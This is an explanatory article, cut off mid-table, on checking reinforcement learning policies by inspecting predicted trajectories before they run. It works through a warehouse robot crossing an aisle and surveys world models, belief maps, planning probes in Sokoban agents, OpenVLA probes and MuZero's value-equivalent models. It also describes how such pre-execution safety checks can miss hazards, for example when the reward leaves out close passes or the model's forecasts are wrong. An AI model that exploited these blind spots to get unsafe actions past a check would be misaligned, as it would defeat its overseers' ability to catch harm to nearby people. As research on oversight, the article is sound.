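# Checking a reinforcement learning policy by inspecting its predicted trajectories before it runs

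## What it means to see a policy's trajectory before it runs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act well by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to increase the total of those numbers over time. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Anyone who runs a policy, especially one that controls a machine among people, would like to know beforehand what it will do. One way to find out is to run the policy first in a world model, a learned predictor of what follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A person or a program can then check the predicted trajectory for danger before the real machine moves.

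Researchers have tried this on toy agents in grid worlds and on much larger systems. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) mentions that Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluated its robot policies inside a simulator made from Veo, a video-generation model. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a world model receives a candidate action for an agent driven by a large language model and predicts whether a later state will be risky and which safety rules it would break.

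### A robot crossing an aisle

Suppose a mobile robot has to cross a ten-metre storage aisle, which takes 50 steps of about 20 centimetres each. A person stands at a shelf a little past the six-metre mark, close to the path the robot would take, and the warehouse requires robots to stay at least one metre away from people.

The state at step t, written s_t, describes the situation at that moment: where the robot is, which way it faces, how fast it moves, and where the person stands. The action a_t is the motor command the robot issues. The environment (the aisle, the floor, and the person) then produces the next state. In practice the robot has only sensor readings, which may miss part of the state, such as a second person behind the shelf. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats that case separately as partial observability. For now, we assume the robot has the full state.

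The reward is a number that the designers assign to each step. Suppose they give the robot 10 points for reaching the far end and subtract 0.1 for every step, to discourage delay, and 100 for a collision. They include no penalty for passing close to somebody. This kind of oversight is common because people usually write rewards for the outcomes they have thought of.

A value function is a kind of forecast that gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards if the agent keeps following its policy. Later rewards often count for less, through a discount factor, but a task of known length doesn't need one. A robot that reliably crosses in 50 steps without hitting anything has a value of 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5 at the start. The related Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

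The trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on up to s_50. The number of steps ahead that a prediction covers is its horizon, T, so here T = 50. Murphy writes out how probable a given trajectory is, and the formula is worth having because nearly everything else follows from it. Without the rewards it reads:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

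Here τ is the trajectory and p_0 gives the probability of each starting state. Each step then contributes two factors. The policy, π, gives the probability that the robot issues this command in this state, and the environment, p, gives the probability of this next state after that command. Because the trajectory depends on both, nobody can work it out from the policy alone.

### What two versions of the robot can show

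Suppose two robots drive equally well, but one is model-free: it learned a policy or a value function directly from experience and has no model to predict what will happen in the aisle. At the start, it can output a motor command, such as "forward, two degrees left", and, if it has a value function, a score, here 5. Very different trajectories can have the same value, so that score fits both a path that brushes past the person's elbow and one that swings wide and makes up the time by driving slightly faster.

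The other robot is model-based. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the environment. With a model, one can try "turn left" from a state, see the result, then go back to the same state and try "turn right". A robot on a real floor must carry on from wherever its last command put it. The model may be known in advance, like the rules of chess, or learned from data. The aisle robot's model is learned, because nobody can write down the rules of a warehouse.

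With a world model the missing factors of the formula have a substitute, and a simulated run, or rollout, becomes possible. The procedure in Murphy's overview is a short loop:

1. Give the current state to the policy and record the action that it picks.
2. Give that state and action to the model and record the next state.
3. Treat the predicted state as the current one and repeat until the horizon.

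For the aisle robot, the result is a predicted trajectory of 50 steps. Suppose it is a straight line that passes 0.4 metres from the person at step 31. Anyone who plots the path will notice that the robot is inside the one-metre limit from step 27 to step 35. The robot still arrives on time and its score is still 5. *Back on Track* (2026), a paper on correcting robot policies during deployment with a world model, defines safety as staying out of a set of failure states and liveness as reaching a set of goal states. The aisle robot's path meets the liveness condition but not the safety condition.

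*SafeDreamer* (2023) includes forecasts of about this length. It describes an agent with a world model that learned to move simulated robots around obstacles. From 25 past video frames and a list of actions, the model predicted the next 45 steps without seeing any further images. In one task the predicted frames show the robot moving right to avoid an obstacle, and in another they show a small racing car gradually steering away from a vase. These are illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often the predictions hold. Because the actions were given, no policy had to choose commands in the imagined frames, and the demonstration covers only the model's half of the formula.

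Some model-based agents can't produce a picture like this because their models predict only rewards and values. A person who wants to see how near the robot comes to the shelf learns little more from those predictions than from a score.

### The claim

Moerland and colleagues write in their survey that model-based reinforcement learning may be important for explainability because it lets the agent "communicate not only its goals, but also the way it intends to achieve them". In the aisle example, the goal is the far end and the way is the path that passes 0.4 metres from a person. "Intends" is a loose word for a machine. Its most literal meaning here is a plan, a sequence of actions that the agent works out by searching its model before it acts.

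*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), which the survey cites for explanations of this sort, takes a slightly different approach. It starts from any reinforcement learning agent and, if the agent has no explicit model, proposes learning one separately, alongside the agent. It then applies the policy and the model in turn, n times, and collects the states and actions along the way. If the model is probabilistic, runs may differ, so the paper suggests following the most likely transition at each step to get a single path. That choice is questionable for a safety check, because a collision with a one-in-twenty chance of happening may never appear on that path. The trace is a simulation of the policy, so the agent need not have planned anything. This widens the claim a good deal, because even the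 model-free robot could get a predicted path if somebody built a model for it.

Van der Waa and colleagues also tried to make raw states easier to read. In their example, an agent must reach the opposite corner of a grid, past traps, a forest and a monster that approaches once the agent comes near. The agent's state holds little more than coordinates, so they propose classifiers that translate each state into concepts such as "next to the monster", and a sentence template that lists the good and bad outcomes on the predicted path. For the aisle robot, the obvious concept would be "within one metre of a person". In a pilot survey, 82 participants looked at example explanations and tended to prefer those about the whole policy to those about the next action. These preferences do not show that anyone caught a dangerous policy by reading an explanation.

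Other user studies get a bit closer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people became significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused an agent to fail after they saw a state in which the agent would have chosen the action they expected. A world model generated that state by running in reverse, from the present back to an earlier situation, so the study is better evidence for showing people a model's output in general than for showing them the future. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez accept that explaining an agent's expected behaviour can make it safer to deploy, but warn that such explanations are often difficult to understand. They compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a familiar one. The complete descriptions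 generally worked better when they were no longer than the others, and no worse when they were longer. For the aisle, this would favour showing the whole path over only the parts that differ from last month's.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found only five that explain an action by the sequence expected to follow it.

Moerland and colleagues treat safety and explainability as separate benefits of models. They describe a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that lets an agent explore only where it can return to a region already known to be safe. Ostafew and colleagues carry the model's uncertainty forward through its predictions to keep within constraints. A scheme by Aswani and colleagues is the closest to the check in the aisle. It uses two models: one helps to choose a policy, and the other, which has bounds on its uncertainty,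 verifies that the proposed policy is safe. None of these methods involves human inspection. Inspecting a predicted trajectory combines safety and explainability, because the forecast that explains the behaviour is also evidence for allowing it.

### Three questions that sound alike

"What is the robot going to do?" can mean at least three things, and people can easily mistake a predicted trajectory for an answer to all of them.

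Seeing a policy's trajectory before it runs can mean reading the agent's plan. Some model-based agents search over possible futures at every step, so they have a plan to read. Murphy describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state and then searches again. The 50 commands the robot works out at the start of the aisle are therefore mostly provisional, and by step 10 it may be following a tenth plan that looks different. Other agents use the model only during training, to produce imagined experience for the policy to learn from, so a robot of this kind enters the aisle with a policy but no plan.

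It can also mean seeing what the policy would do. For any one state, we can find this exactly by giving the policy the state and reading its command, or the probabilities of several commands if the policy is random. This requires no world model, but somebody has to supply the state, and the states at steps 27 to 35 do not exist yet.

Seeing a policy's trajectory can also mean predicting what would happen in the aisle. This is what the person at the shelf cares about, and it depends on the floor, the load, the wheels and the person. Suppose the model comes from recordings in which people at shelves stood still, and it predicts that the robot will pass the person at a distance of 1.2 metres. At step 25 the person steps back to read a label, and the robot, which has never had to react to that, hits them. The policy acted in each state as it always would have, and any plan was sensible given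 the model, but the model's forecast of the world was wrong.

In the formula, the check replaces the real environment p with the model's estimate, p̂, and leaves the policy unchanged. The reliability of its answer about the aisle therefore depends on how closely p̂ matches p along the path being checked. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so small errors can build up over 50 steps. A poor match can cause the check to pass an unsafe policy (a missed hazard) or reject a safe one (a false alarm).

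*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* reports that giving the world model's predictions a larger part in the agent's decisions did not steadily improve safety. This is evidence against the assumption that looking ahead with a mediocre model must be better than not looking ahead. The study also tested the predictions against recorded trajectories, separately from the agent's behaviour. That seems the right approach, because an agent can behave well when the forecast is wrong and badly when it is accurate.

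### The steps of the check

The check starts with a source of trajectories, which can be a plan the agent already computes, the agent's own model, or a separate model trained for the purpose. The policy is simulated from the situation at hand, several times if chance plays a part. A judge, which can be a person with a plot or a one-line rule about the one-metre limit, then decides whether the predicted trajectories are safe. The next decision is whether to run the policy, change the action, or stop and ask someone. The model itself should also be tested against what really happens in the aisle, preferably with data that wasn't used to train the policy. This is because, according to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a policy trained inside a model has adapted to the model's errors, so the same model cannot certify it alone.

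## Why a model-free policy does not reveal where it is heading

Because of how it was trained, the model-free robot at the start of the aisle can output only a motor command and perhaps a score. According to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a model-free agent stores a policy, a set of Q-values (the total reward to expect from each action), or both. By definition, it has no estimate of the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state after each action.

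The next state does play a part in training. In Q-learning, the standard algorithm of this kind, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and then changes one number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm uses s′ only to look up the best Q-value available there. Some agents keep a buffer of past transitions while they learn, but the finished Q-values don't include it. After enough updates, the robot has a good estimate of the reward that follows "forward, two degrees left", but no record of where that command leads.

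Even with full access to a model-free policy, an engineer can't tell where the robot is heading, because the policy doesn't predict the states that follow its actions. She could list the robot's command for every possible state in the aisle and still not know which of those states the robot will pass through.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They criticise earlier work for often confusing the three. In their terms, a policy gives the behaviour, while a Q-value is a prediction of only one outcome, the total reward.

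### Two paths with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use a very small decision problem to prove that a value can't show which path an agent expects to follow. The agent starts at A and moves up to B or down to C. From either one, it chooses up or down again, and the episode ends. Nothing is random, and rewards are not discounted.

| State | Up | Down |
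|---|---|---|
| A | reward 0, leads to B | reward 0, leads to C |
| B | reward 2, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| C | reward 1, episode ends | reward 2, episode ends |

The agent can earn at most 2 from A, by going either up twice or down twice. After training, both moves at A therefore have a Q-value of 2, and the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily. Someone who sees only the 2 cannot tell which path the agent will take, and the same is true of the aisle robot's score of 5.

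Yau and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can reliably reconstruct the expected path from the Q-values after training whenever a problem has more than one optimal policy. For instance, a program could not reliably predict an agent's path from the paths of earlier agents with similar Q-values. The ambiguity gets worse in longer chains of such choices, because more states could have contributed to the same Q-value.

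The paper also claims a broader result, a proof that no method applied after training could produce such explanations, but the example does not show this. Someone who has the table above and all six Q-values can see that up leads from A to B, and that the agent will then choose up again because its Q-value there is 2 against 1. They lack only the agent's tie-breaking choice at A, which they can find by querying the policy there.

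The table shows where the policy is heading because it contains the dynamics. Swapping the two routes out of A, so that up leads to C and down leads to B, changes both paths but leaves every Q-value the same. Even a complete set of Q-values can therefore fit two environments with different dynamics.

The theorem shows that values alone don't reveal where a model-free agent is heading. The agent can still be forecast if someone supplies the dynamics, as van der Waa and colleagues do by simulating a policy in a separately trained model. Yau and colleagues compare their own method with this one, but they want to identify the future states that went into the Q-values during training.

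### Recording visits during training

Their remedy is to record those states as the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the algorithm keeps what they call a belief map, H(s,a). "Belief" is a generous word for it, since the map is an array of expected counts. It has one entry for every state-action pair in the problem, and the entry gives the number of times the agent should visit that pair after taking action a in state s. Later visits count for less if later rewards do. The update rule copies Q-learning:

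$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The array **1** replaces the reward, with a 1 at the state-action pair the agent has just visited and 0 everywhere else.

The map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected count by the reward for that pair, R, and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

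$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues prove that this condition holds throughout training if H and Q both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. It holds at the start because both sides are zero. Multiplying the update for H by the rewards gives the update for Q, so if the condition holds before an update, it also holds afterwards.

We can work through two steps of the branching problem by hand, with α set to ½, no discount, everything starting at zero, and the agent going up twice. Updating the last move first is easiest.

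1. At B, going up earns 2, so Q(B, up) becomes ½ × 2 = 1. The map H(B, up) gets ½ at the entry for (B, up).
2. At A, going up earns 0 and leads to B, where the best Q-value is now 1. Q(A, up) becomes ½ × (0 + 1) = ½. The map H(A, up) gets ½ at the entry for (A, up), plus half of H(B, up), which puts ¼ at the entry for (B, up).

Multiplying the entries of H(A, up) by their rewards gives ½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = ½, which equals Q(A, up), so the condition holds. With more practice, both entries approach 1 and the Q-value approaches 2. The map for going down at A approaches 1 at both (A, down) and (C, down), and Q(A, down) also approaches 2. The two actions therefore approach the same Q-value but have different maps. Yau and colleagues found a case of this in a taxi simulation, where the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two distinct routes that were equally good.

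In a map like this for the aisle robot, the entries for states near the person would add up to 9, because the robot spends nine steps of the straight path inside the one-metre limit. A judge could reject the policy on that number even though the reward doesn't depend on it. But 9 is an average, so a robot that spends 18 steps near the person in half of its runs and none in the rest would have the same total. The map also doesn't show the order in which the robot visits the states.

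Belief maps resemble the older successor representation, which stores the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under a fixed policy. Murphy notes that these counts are useful for computing the policy's value under any new reward function without running rollouts. Earlier work used the representation mainly to help agents adapt when the task changes, whereas Yau and colleagues wanted counts that were guaranteed to match the agent's Q-values.

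Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions. That is true of the counts for any one starting state. But if the counts are exact for every starting state and the discount factor γ is below 1, the one-step transitions under that policy can be recovered as M(I + γM)⁻¹, where M is the table of counts and I is the identity matrix. Learned counts are approximate, and the recovered transitions would still describe only the policy that produced the counts, so they couldn't show what happens if the robot does something else.

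### What the map records

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on a simplified game of blackjack, in which the player can only take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). They added four final states (bust, won, drew and lost) to satisfy the condition on rewards, and trained the agent for 500,000 episodes. When the player has 10 against the dealer's 7, most of the weight in the map for "hit" is on high sums, which fits an agent that keeps taking cards until its total is high enough. The map has a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

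Yau and colleagues also trained an agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it played badly, tending to stick too early. Its belief map showed why: the agent gave too much weight to going bust after a hit. Simulating the agent forward would show how it plays, but not this mistaken expectation.

H records what the agent learned in training, which is useful for debugging the agent. But this is a serious weakness for the check in the aisle, because nothing updates H when the world changes. If nobody stood near the robot's path during training, the entries for states close to a person would be zero, and the check would pass a robot that is about to brush past someone's elbow. Yau and colleagues give several reasons why learned values and forward simulations can disagree, including randomness, differences between training and test environments, biases in the learning method, and the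 reuse of stored experience.

In a test on cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, repeated simulations from the same start followed exactly the same path, but the belief map was spread over many states. The proposed explanation is that the agent sees only a coarse version of the state, while the real system is chaotic, so small differences matter.

The guarantee also fails when neural networks replace the tables. A network starts with random weights, so H and Q don't begin at zero and the first step of the proof is false. Changing the weights to correct one entry usually shifts others, which also undermines the second step. The networks still produced recognisable maps for cartpole and the taxi, but Yau and colleagues warn that with deep Q-learning a map could misrepresent an agent's intention.

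The size of the maps is an obstacle even without neural networks. The coarse version of cartpole has 162 states and two actions, which makes 324 state-action pairs, so a full set of maps has 324² = 104,976 entries. Yau and colleagues suggest keeping the map over a few human concepts instead. For the aisle robot, "within one metre of a person" would be a good candidate.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the belief map as a plug-in for value-based methods, which is accurate only if the map is added before training starts. An operator who receives a finished policy could estimate expected visits by running it many times in the aisle, but the check is supposed to happen before the policy runs there.

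### Plans inside a model-free agent

Some model-free agents contain information about the future as well as a mapping from states to actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent had no explicit world model, but its network had three layers with memory and ran three rounds of computation before every move.

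Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto each square and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each of the smallest probes had 160 parameters and saw only the activations for one square. The researchers trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board, so most of the information about later moves came from the agent's own computation.

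When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some plans had flaws, such as a missing arrow. The plans improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. The agent took the short route by default. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if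 the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the gap is large in most columns. This is good evidence that the decoded plans help to produce the agent's moves. It also makes the plans better candidates for inspection than a belief map, since the agent computes them for the current board.

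Bush and colleagues could label a square only after watching a full episode to see what the agent did there. A similar probe for the aisle robot would need thousands of recorded crossings, which should include people near the path. Collecting those recordings could endanger people, a risk that doesn't arise in Sokoban. Sokoban is also deterministic and fully visible, so a plan that fits the board will normally work as predicted. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

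### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct the dynamics of its environment.

The theorem has fairly demanding assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent observes it fully, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the shelf, then the far end", and they can offer alternatives. For every goal of up to n steps in this sense, with n above 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Under these conditions, one can recover each transition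 probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices. They give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways and observe which one its action pursues. Since the agent is competent, its choice indicates which alternative is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices determine the transition probabilities. The method queries the policy without executing any actions, which makes it attractive for a check before the policy runs.

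For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with n = 51, the bound puts the recovered probability of a transition within 0.1 of the truth when the true probability is one half, and within about 0.02 when it is 1%. An error of 0.02 is twice the 1% probability itself, so the recovered figure could be zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but these are often the ones that matter for a safety check, such as a person stepping backwards at the wrong moment.

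A second theorem shows that if an agent is only good at goals it can reach with its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. The first theorem does not apply to the aisle robot for a different reason. The robot has a single task and does not take goals as input, so we cannot test which of two alternatives it would pursue.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did not meet the assumptions, since each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This is encouraging, but a warehouse has far more than 20 states.

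The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. It also doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds in those environments.

### Probing a robot policy

The work closest to the aisle example is *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025), which probed OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, which Molinari and colleagues count as a special case of policy-based reinforcement learning.

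In an experiment on 400 episodes from LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, probes used OpenVLA's activations to predict how its embedding, an internal summary of the scene, would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. On test data, the best probes explained between 9% and 18% of the variation one step ahead, depending on the set of tasks, and between 52% and 67% at 30 steps. Changes over one step are harder to predict because the scene barely changes and noise dominates. The probes that used activations beat probes given only the current embedding in every comparison, and in most comparisons the confidence intervals did not overlap.

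This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban study provides. At 30 steps, the best probe for each set of tasks received the embedding as well as the activations. A probe could also do fairly well from the current task and how far it has progressed, without any representation of what a particular movement causes. Bush and colleagues altered their agent's activations to see whether it would behave differently, but Molinari and colleagues did not do this with the arm.

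The output is also hard to inspect. Molinari and colleagues averaged the embedding over all parts of the image, so a predicted change can't be traced to a particular object, such as a mug or a hand. They propose a system that would translate predicted changes into readable features and let a person approve or veto the action, but they did not build it. The probes suggest that a robot policy carries some information about what will happen next, but not yet in a form that a safety officer could use.

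### How far the contrast holds

Given these results, it is hard to maintain that only model-based agents have a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and allows that even an action policy can count as containing one implicitly. The two kinds of agent still differ in what an engineer can inspect without extra work. If the aisle robot has a model that predicts positions, she can produce a path on the day it arrives. If the robot is model-free, she needs a belief map started before training, probes and the recorded runs to train them, a policy she can query with enough different goals, or a separate model of the aisle.

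## Choosing the source: the agent's own plan or a simulated run

An engineer can get a predicted trajectory for the aisle robot in two ways. If the robot plans, she can copy the action sequence its planner has just chosen, along with the states the model predicts on the way. She can also simulate a run of the robot in a world model. The two methods can produce different paths even with the same robot and model.

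For some robots, a simulated run is the only source of predicted trajectories. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that learned from imagined experience may never query its model after training, so it has no plan to inspect.

### Plans that last one step

In model-predictive control, the agent compares many action sequences of length H in its model and picks the one with the highest predicted total:

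$$a^*_t,\dots,a^*_{t+H-1} = \arg\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\hat r_{t+k} + \hat V(\hat s_{t+H})\right]$$

Each r̂ is a predicted reward, and V̂ is the predicted value of the sequence's final state. Some planners leave out V̂ and so ignore everything after the last step. The robot carries out only the first action before it searches again.

Suppose the aisle robot plans 10 steps ahead, which is two metres. Its first plan stops at the two-metre mark, so it doesn't show the person beyond the six-metre mark. The robot enters the one-metre limit at step 27, and the first plan that reaches this point is the one it computes at step 17. A judge who reads every plan would get ten steps' warning. If the planner uses V̂, the rest of the journey also affects its choice, but only as a single number.

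Even then, the robot may not follow the whole plan. It replans at step 18, which lets it respond if the person moves. The new plan also extends one step further into the future, so a different sequence may be best even if the model is perfect. If a judge approves the ten actions planned at step 17, the robot may still take different actions in place of the last nine.

To forecast what a planning robot will really do, the engineer has to simulate the planner as well, with a full search at every predicted state. Forecasting the whole 50-step aisle crossing takes 50 searches. The last starts at step 49 and looks ten steps further, so the model has to predict up to step 59.

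She could instead make the robot carry out the whole sequence without replanning. The judge would then know the actions in advance, but a robot that can't change course is more dangerous if the person steps back.

Whether anyone can read the predicted states depends on the model. *Visual Foresight*, one of the early systems in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, predicted future camera images from a robot's actions and replanned repeatedly, so a person could look at what the planner was comparing. A later system, PlaNet, predicted latent states, which are compact internal descriptions, and planned without decoding each one into an image. This takes the planner less computation, but the judge gets a list of numbers and needs a decoder to see it as a picture.

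### The most visited branch of a tree search

MuZero, which matched the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi, plans by searching a tree of possible futures. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three learned parts. The first turns the current state into a latent state z. The second predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and an action. The third takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy prior, π_θ, which is a set of probabilities that serve as a first guess at how good each action is.

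MuZero simulates many paths through the tree. At each point on a path, it picks the action that maximises

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here Q is the estimated value of the action, N(z,a) is the number of times the search has tried action a at z, and c is a weight. The second term is larger for actions with a high prior and few visits. When the search ends, MuZero chooses its real move according to the visit counts at the root, so the most visited move is the most likely.

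We can extract something like a plan from MuZero's search tree by starting at the root and following the most visited action at each level. The later steps of this branch rest on less evidence than the first. If 100 simulated paths leave the root and 70% of them follow the preferred action at each level, only about 17 are still on the branch after five steps. The branch is also as provisional as any other plan, because MuZero searches again after every move.

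### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

In standard MuZero, the states along this branch are latent, and the system has no decoder for them. During training, MuZero unrolls its model along a segment of real experience and corrects its predictions of rewards, values and the actions chosen by the search, but it never has to predict what the next state looks like.

The theory behind such models is called value equivalence. It starts from the Bellman update, which takes a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, and looks one step ahead:

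$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same result as the real environment for every combination of the two. It may be wrong about anything that doesn't change the result.

In the aisle, this could include the distance to the person. Suppose that the robot's command at step 30 takes it to within 0.4 metres of the person, but the model predicts 1.2 metres. The reward for the step is −0.1 in both cases. The robot then has 19 steps left to the far end, which are worth 10 − 19 × 0.1 = 8.1 from either position. The update is 8.0 with either the real environment or the model, so by this standard the model has made no error, even though it has missed the only hazard in the aisle.

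Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something an agent must know to act safely. The aisle robot's designers created this situation by leaving close passes out of the reward.

Adding functions to the set makes the test stricter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true one is left. For the aisle, adding a function that equals 1 within one metre of a person and 0 elsewhere would be enough, because the model's update would then be wrong by exactly 1. In practice, this means training the model to predict close passes as well as reward. However, this requires someone to think of the hazard first, which the designers had already failed to do once.

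Training a decoder afterwards would be a weaker remedy. If the model gives the same latent state to a robot at 0.4 metres and a robot at 1.2 metres, the decoder has to draw the same picture for both. That may be worse than no picture, because a judge would see a complete-looking aisle with a person in it and have no reason to doubt the distance.

### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

A model that ignores the person might at least predict reward well, since it is trained to do so. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training objective in these terms, and He and colleagues tested whether trained MuZero models do predict reward well. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

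When the actions came from MuZero's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon. The longest horizons tested were only 10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout, no longer than the sequences used in training. He et al. conclude that the models are not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

They then evaluated every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. Early models made large errors on later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The pattern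 was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

An engineer who updates the aisle robot's policy therefore cannot assume that last month's model will predict the new policy as well as it predicted the old one. It is also risky to rely on the model's answer to "what if it turned left here?" if the robot almost never turns left there. The model is probably more reliable on the most visited branch than on most others, because the policy prior steers the search towards familiar actions.

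He and colleagues found evidence of this steering when they gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network's estimates with random simulated play. Searching the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the true dynamics.

The experiments covered one algorithm in three deterministic, fully visible environments. He et al. caution against applying the results to other kinds of model, particularly those with additional training objectives. But they measured errors in reward, which MuZero learns to predict. There is little reason to expect it to be more accurate about things it never had to predict, such as where a person is standing.

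### Simulating a policy that does not look ahead

The Dreamer family of agents uses its world model mainly for training, on trajectories generated in latent space. When an agent acts in its actual environment, it still converts observations into latent states, but it doesn't need to predict future states.

The engineer can extend one of these practice runs from the current situation. A Dreamer policy takes latent states as input, so the model can pass its predictions directly to the policy, and only the judge needs images. Many such agents already have a decoder because they learn to reconstruct their observations during training. Some variants lack one, including Dreaming, according to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*. The drawback of a Dreamer rollout is that it tests the policy in the same model it was trained in.

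A model-free policy has had no such exposure, so a separately trained model gives it a more independent test. But the model must produce the same kind of input that the policy normally receives. If the aisle robot steers by camera, the model must generate camera images accurate enough for the policy to respond as it would to real ones. A map of positions would be easier to predict and far easier to judge, but the policy couldn't use it.

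### Plans and simulations compared in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) make the most direct comparison of plans and simulations in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and tried to predict what each would do over the next five steps.

For each agent they trained a predictor, a separate neural network that saw the current board and the agent's current action. As a baseline, it saw nothing else. In the "inner state" condition, it also received some of the computation behind the agent's choice:

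| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor also received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned model with a fixed algorithm | The most visited branch |
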